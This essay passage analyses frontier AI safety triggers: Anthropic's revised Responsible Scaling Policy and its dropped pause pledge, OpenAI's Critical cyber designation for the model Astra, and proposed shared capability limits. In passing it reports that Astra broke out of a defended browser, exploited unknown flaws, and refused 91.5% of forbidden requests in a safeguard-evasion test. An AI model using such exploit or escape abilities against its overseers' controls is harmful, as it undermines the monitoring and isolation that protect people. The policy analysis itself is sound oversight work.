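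The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage, and one concerns automated research. Only the last can explicitly be met by something Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. Anthropic will treat it as met if AI could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double the normal rate, probably because of automation.

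In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain. To apply this test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. The policy sets no probability above which the company "expects" a doubling, and the company makes the judgement itself. An outside panel could forecast the same quantity, but the test doesn't require Anthropic to consult one.

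The older policy gave forecasts another role, besides the informal predictions between rounds of tests. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. A forecast about a competitor could therefore have led Anthropic to loosen its safeguards as well as tighten them.

Measurements can come too late. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models gave real help with dangerous biology, but says such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Safeguards also take time to build. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes one way around these delays. The company expected its models' hacking skills to keep improving, so it planned as though each new model could reach the High level. This resembles the first stage in Bangladesh,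 where a forecast triggered cheap preparations before anyone committed to the expensive step.

### The Critical designation for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model in development. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

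"Cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model had reached the threshold. It is closer to a forecast of what further tests would show, although OpenAI gave no probability. A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold may do so while thinking the model is probably below it. This is sensible if waiting for proof would be dangerous.

OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

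On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra used two previously unknown flaws. In experts' tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and initially limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers. It planned to give access later to a wider group doing defensive work.

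This is good evidence that a threshold changed what a company did. The measurement came before the restrictions, OpenAI credited it, and the restrictions matched the danger measured. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the Hugging Face attack in July as a reason for caution. The attack better explains the general pause in training, while the limits on Astra's cyber capabilities fit the designation more closely. OpenAI might have limited access to such a capable hacking tool even if it had never defined a Critical level.

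The framework also left OpenAI a lot of discretion. In Bangladesh the agency had to send a fixed sum to households on a list. OpenAI had to ensure that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it decided for itself that they did. Its evidence included a test of attempts to get around the safeguards, in which Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. The announcement doesn't give a minimum refusal rate for release.

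According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting its safety framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023. Rules written for much weaker models may well need rewriting, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can redefine it as its models reach it.

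### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's original policy had a more demanding trigger, a pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was well below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

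Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now distinguishes between what it will do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards as commitments, but moved some stronger ones, such as protecting its models from theft by hostile states, to its recommendations for the industry. It also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

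Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change:

- Thresholds proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
- It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Governments have moved slowly and now put more weight on growth and competitiveness.
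- It may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also says in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this situation has not yet arisen, which means it removed the pledge before having to choose whether to keep it.

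These reasons are plausible, but also convenient for a company that wants to keep training models. Williams and Freund think the collective problem is real. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise it would not keep. But they point out that a pause would have sent a stronger signal of danger than a report can, and that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation.

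They describe another problem with the old pledge. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. The people who read the river gauge in Bangladesh had no such incentive to report a low number. A more severe action can therefore make a trigger less effective if the organisation that must take the action also does the measuring.

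The policy worked better when the required action was manageable. Anthropic says the need to comply led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it activated the required safeguards for the relevant models. In borderline cases it applied safeguards without being sure that a model had passed the threshold, much as OpenAI later did with Astra. This is the company's own account, but developing and activating the filters were specific actions that followed from a rule it had published in advance.

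Anthropic gave up the pledge but had still decided by December 2026 to delay the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks. It said the decision did not depend on any safety incident. A company may pause without having promised to, but nobody can count on that in advance.

### How binding a trigger should be

A trigger changes an action only if the threshold is clear, people trust the forecast or measurement, and the commitment is hard to revise. The three examples differ on each point.

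| | Flood payments | OpenAI's Critical level | Anthropic's former pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A forecast river level in metres | Abilities described in words | Abilities described in words |
| Who judges whether it has been reached | Forecasters who do not pay for the response | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Action | A fixed payment | Safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient | A pause until safeguards are ready |
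| Who can change the rule | The aid agencies that agreed it | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. The July 2026 version was the ninth in under three years and the fifth that year. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told him so more than a dozen times. The company therefore lost some trust by revising the policy, but not enough to prevent the revision.

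Companies need some freedom to revise their policies. In 2023 Anthropic's models were essentially chat programs, and the company could not specify safeguards for systems several generations away. Revisions can also tighten a policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A reasonable compromise would let a company revise a threshold only with an outside body's consent or after a delay long enough that the change could not apply to a model already in testing.

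The companies' own solution is for all of them to accept the same limits, so that caution doesn't put any one of them at a disadvantage. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed shared limits on AI capabilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

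Perplexity is a number, so it makes a clearer threshold than a description of abilities. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
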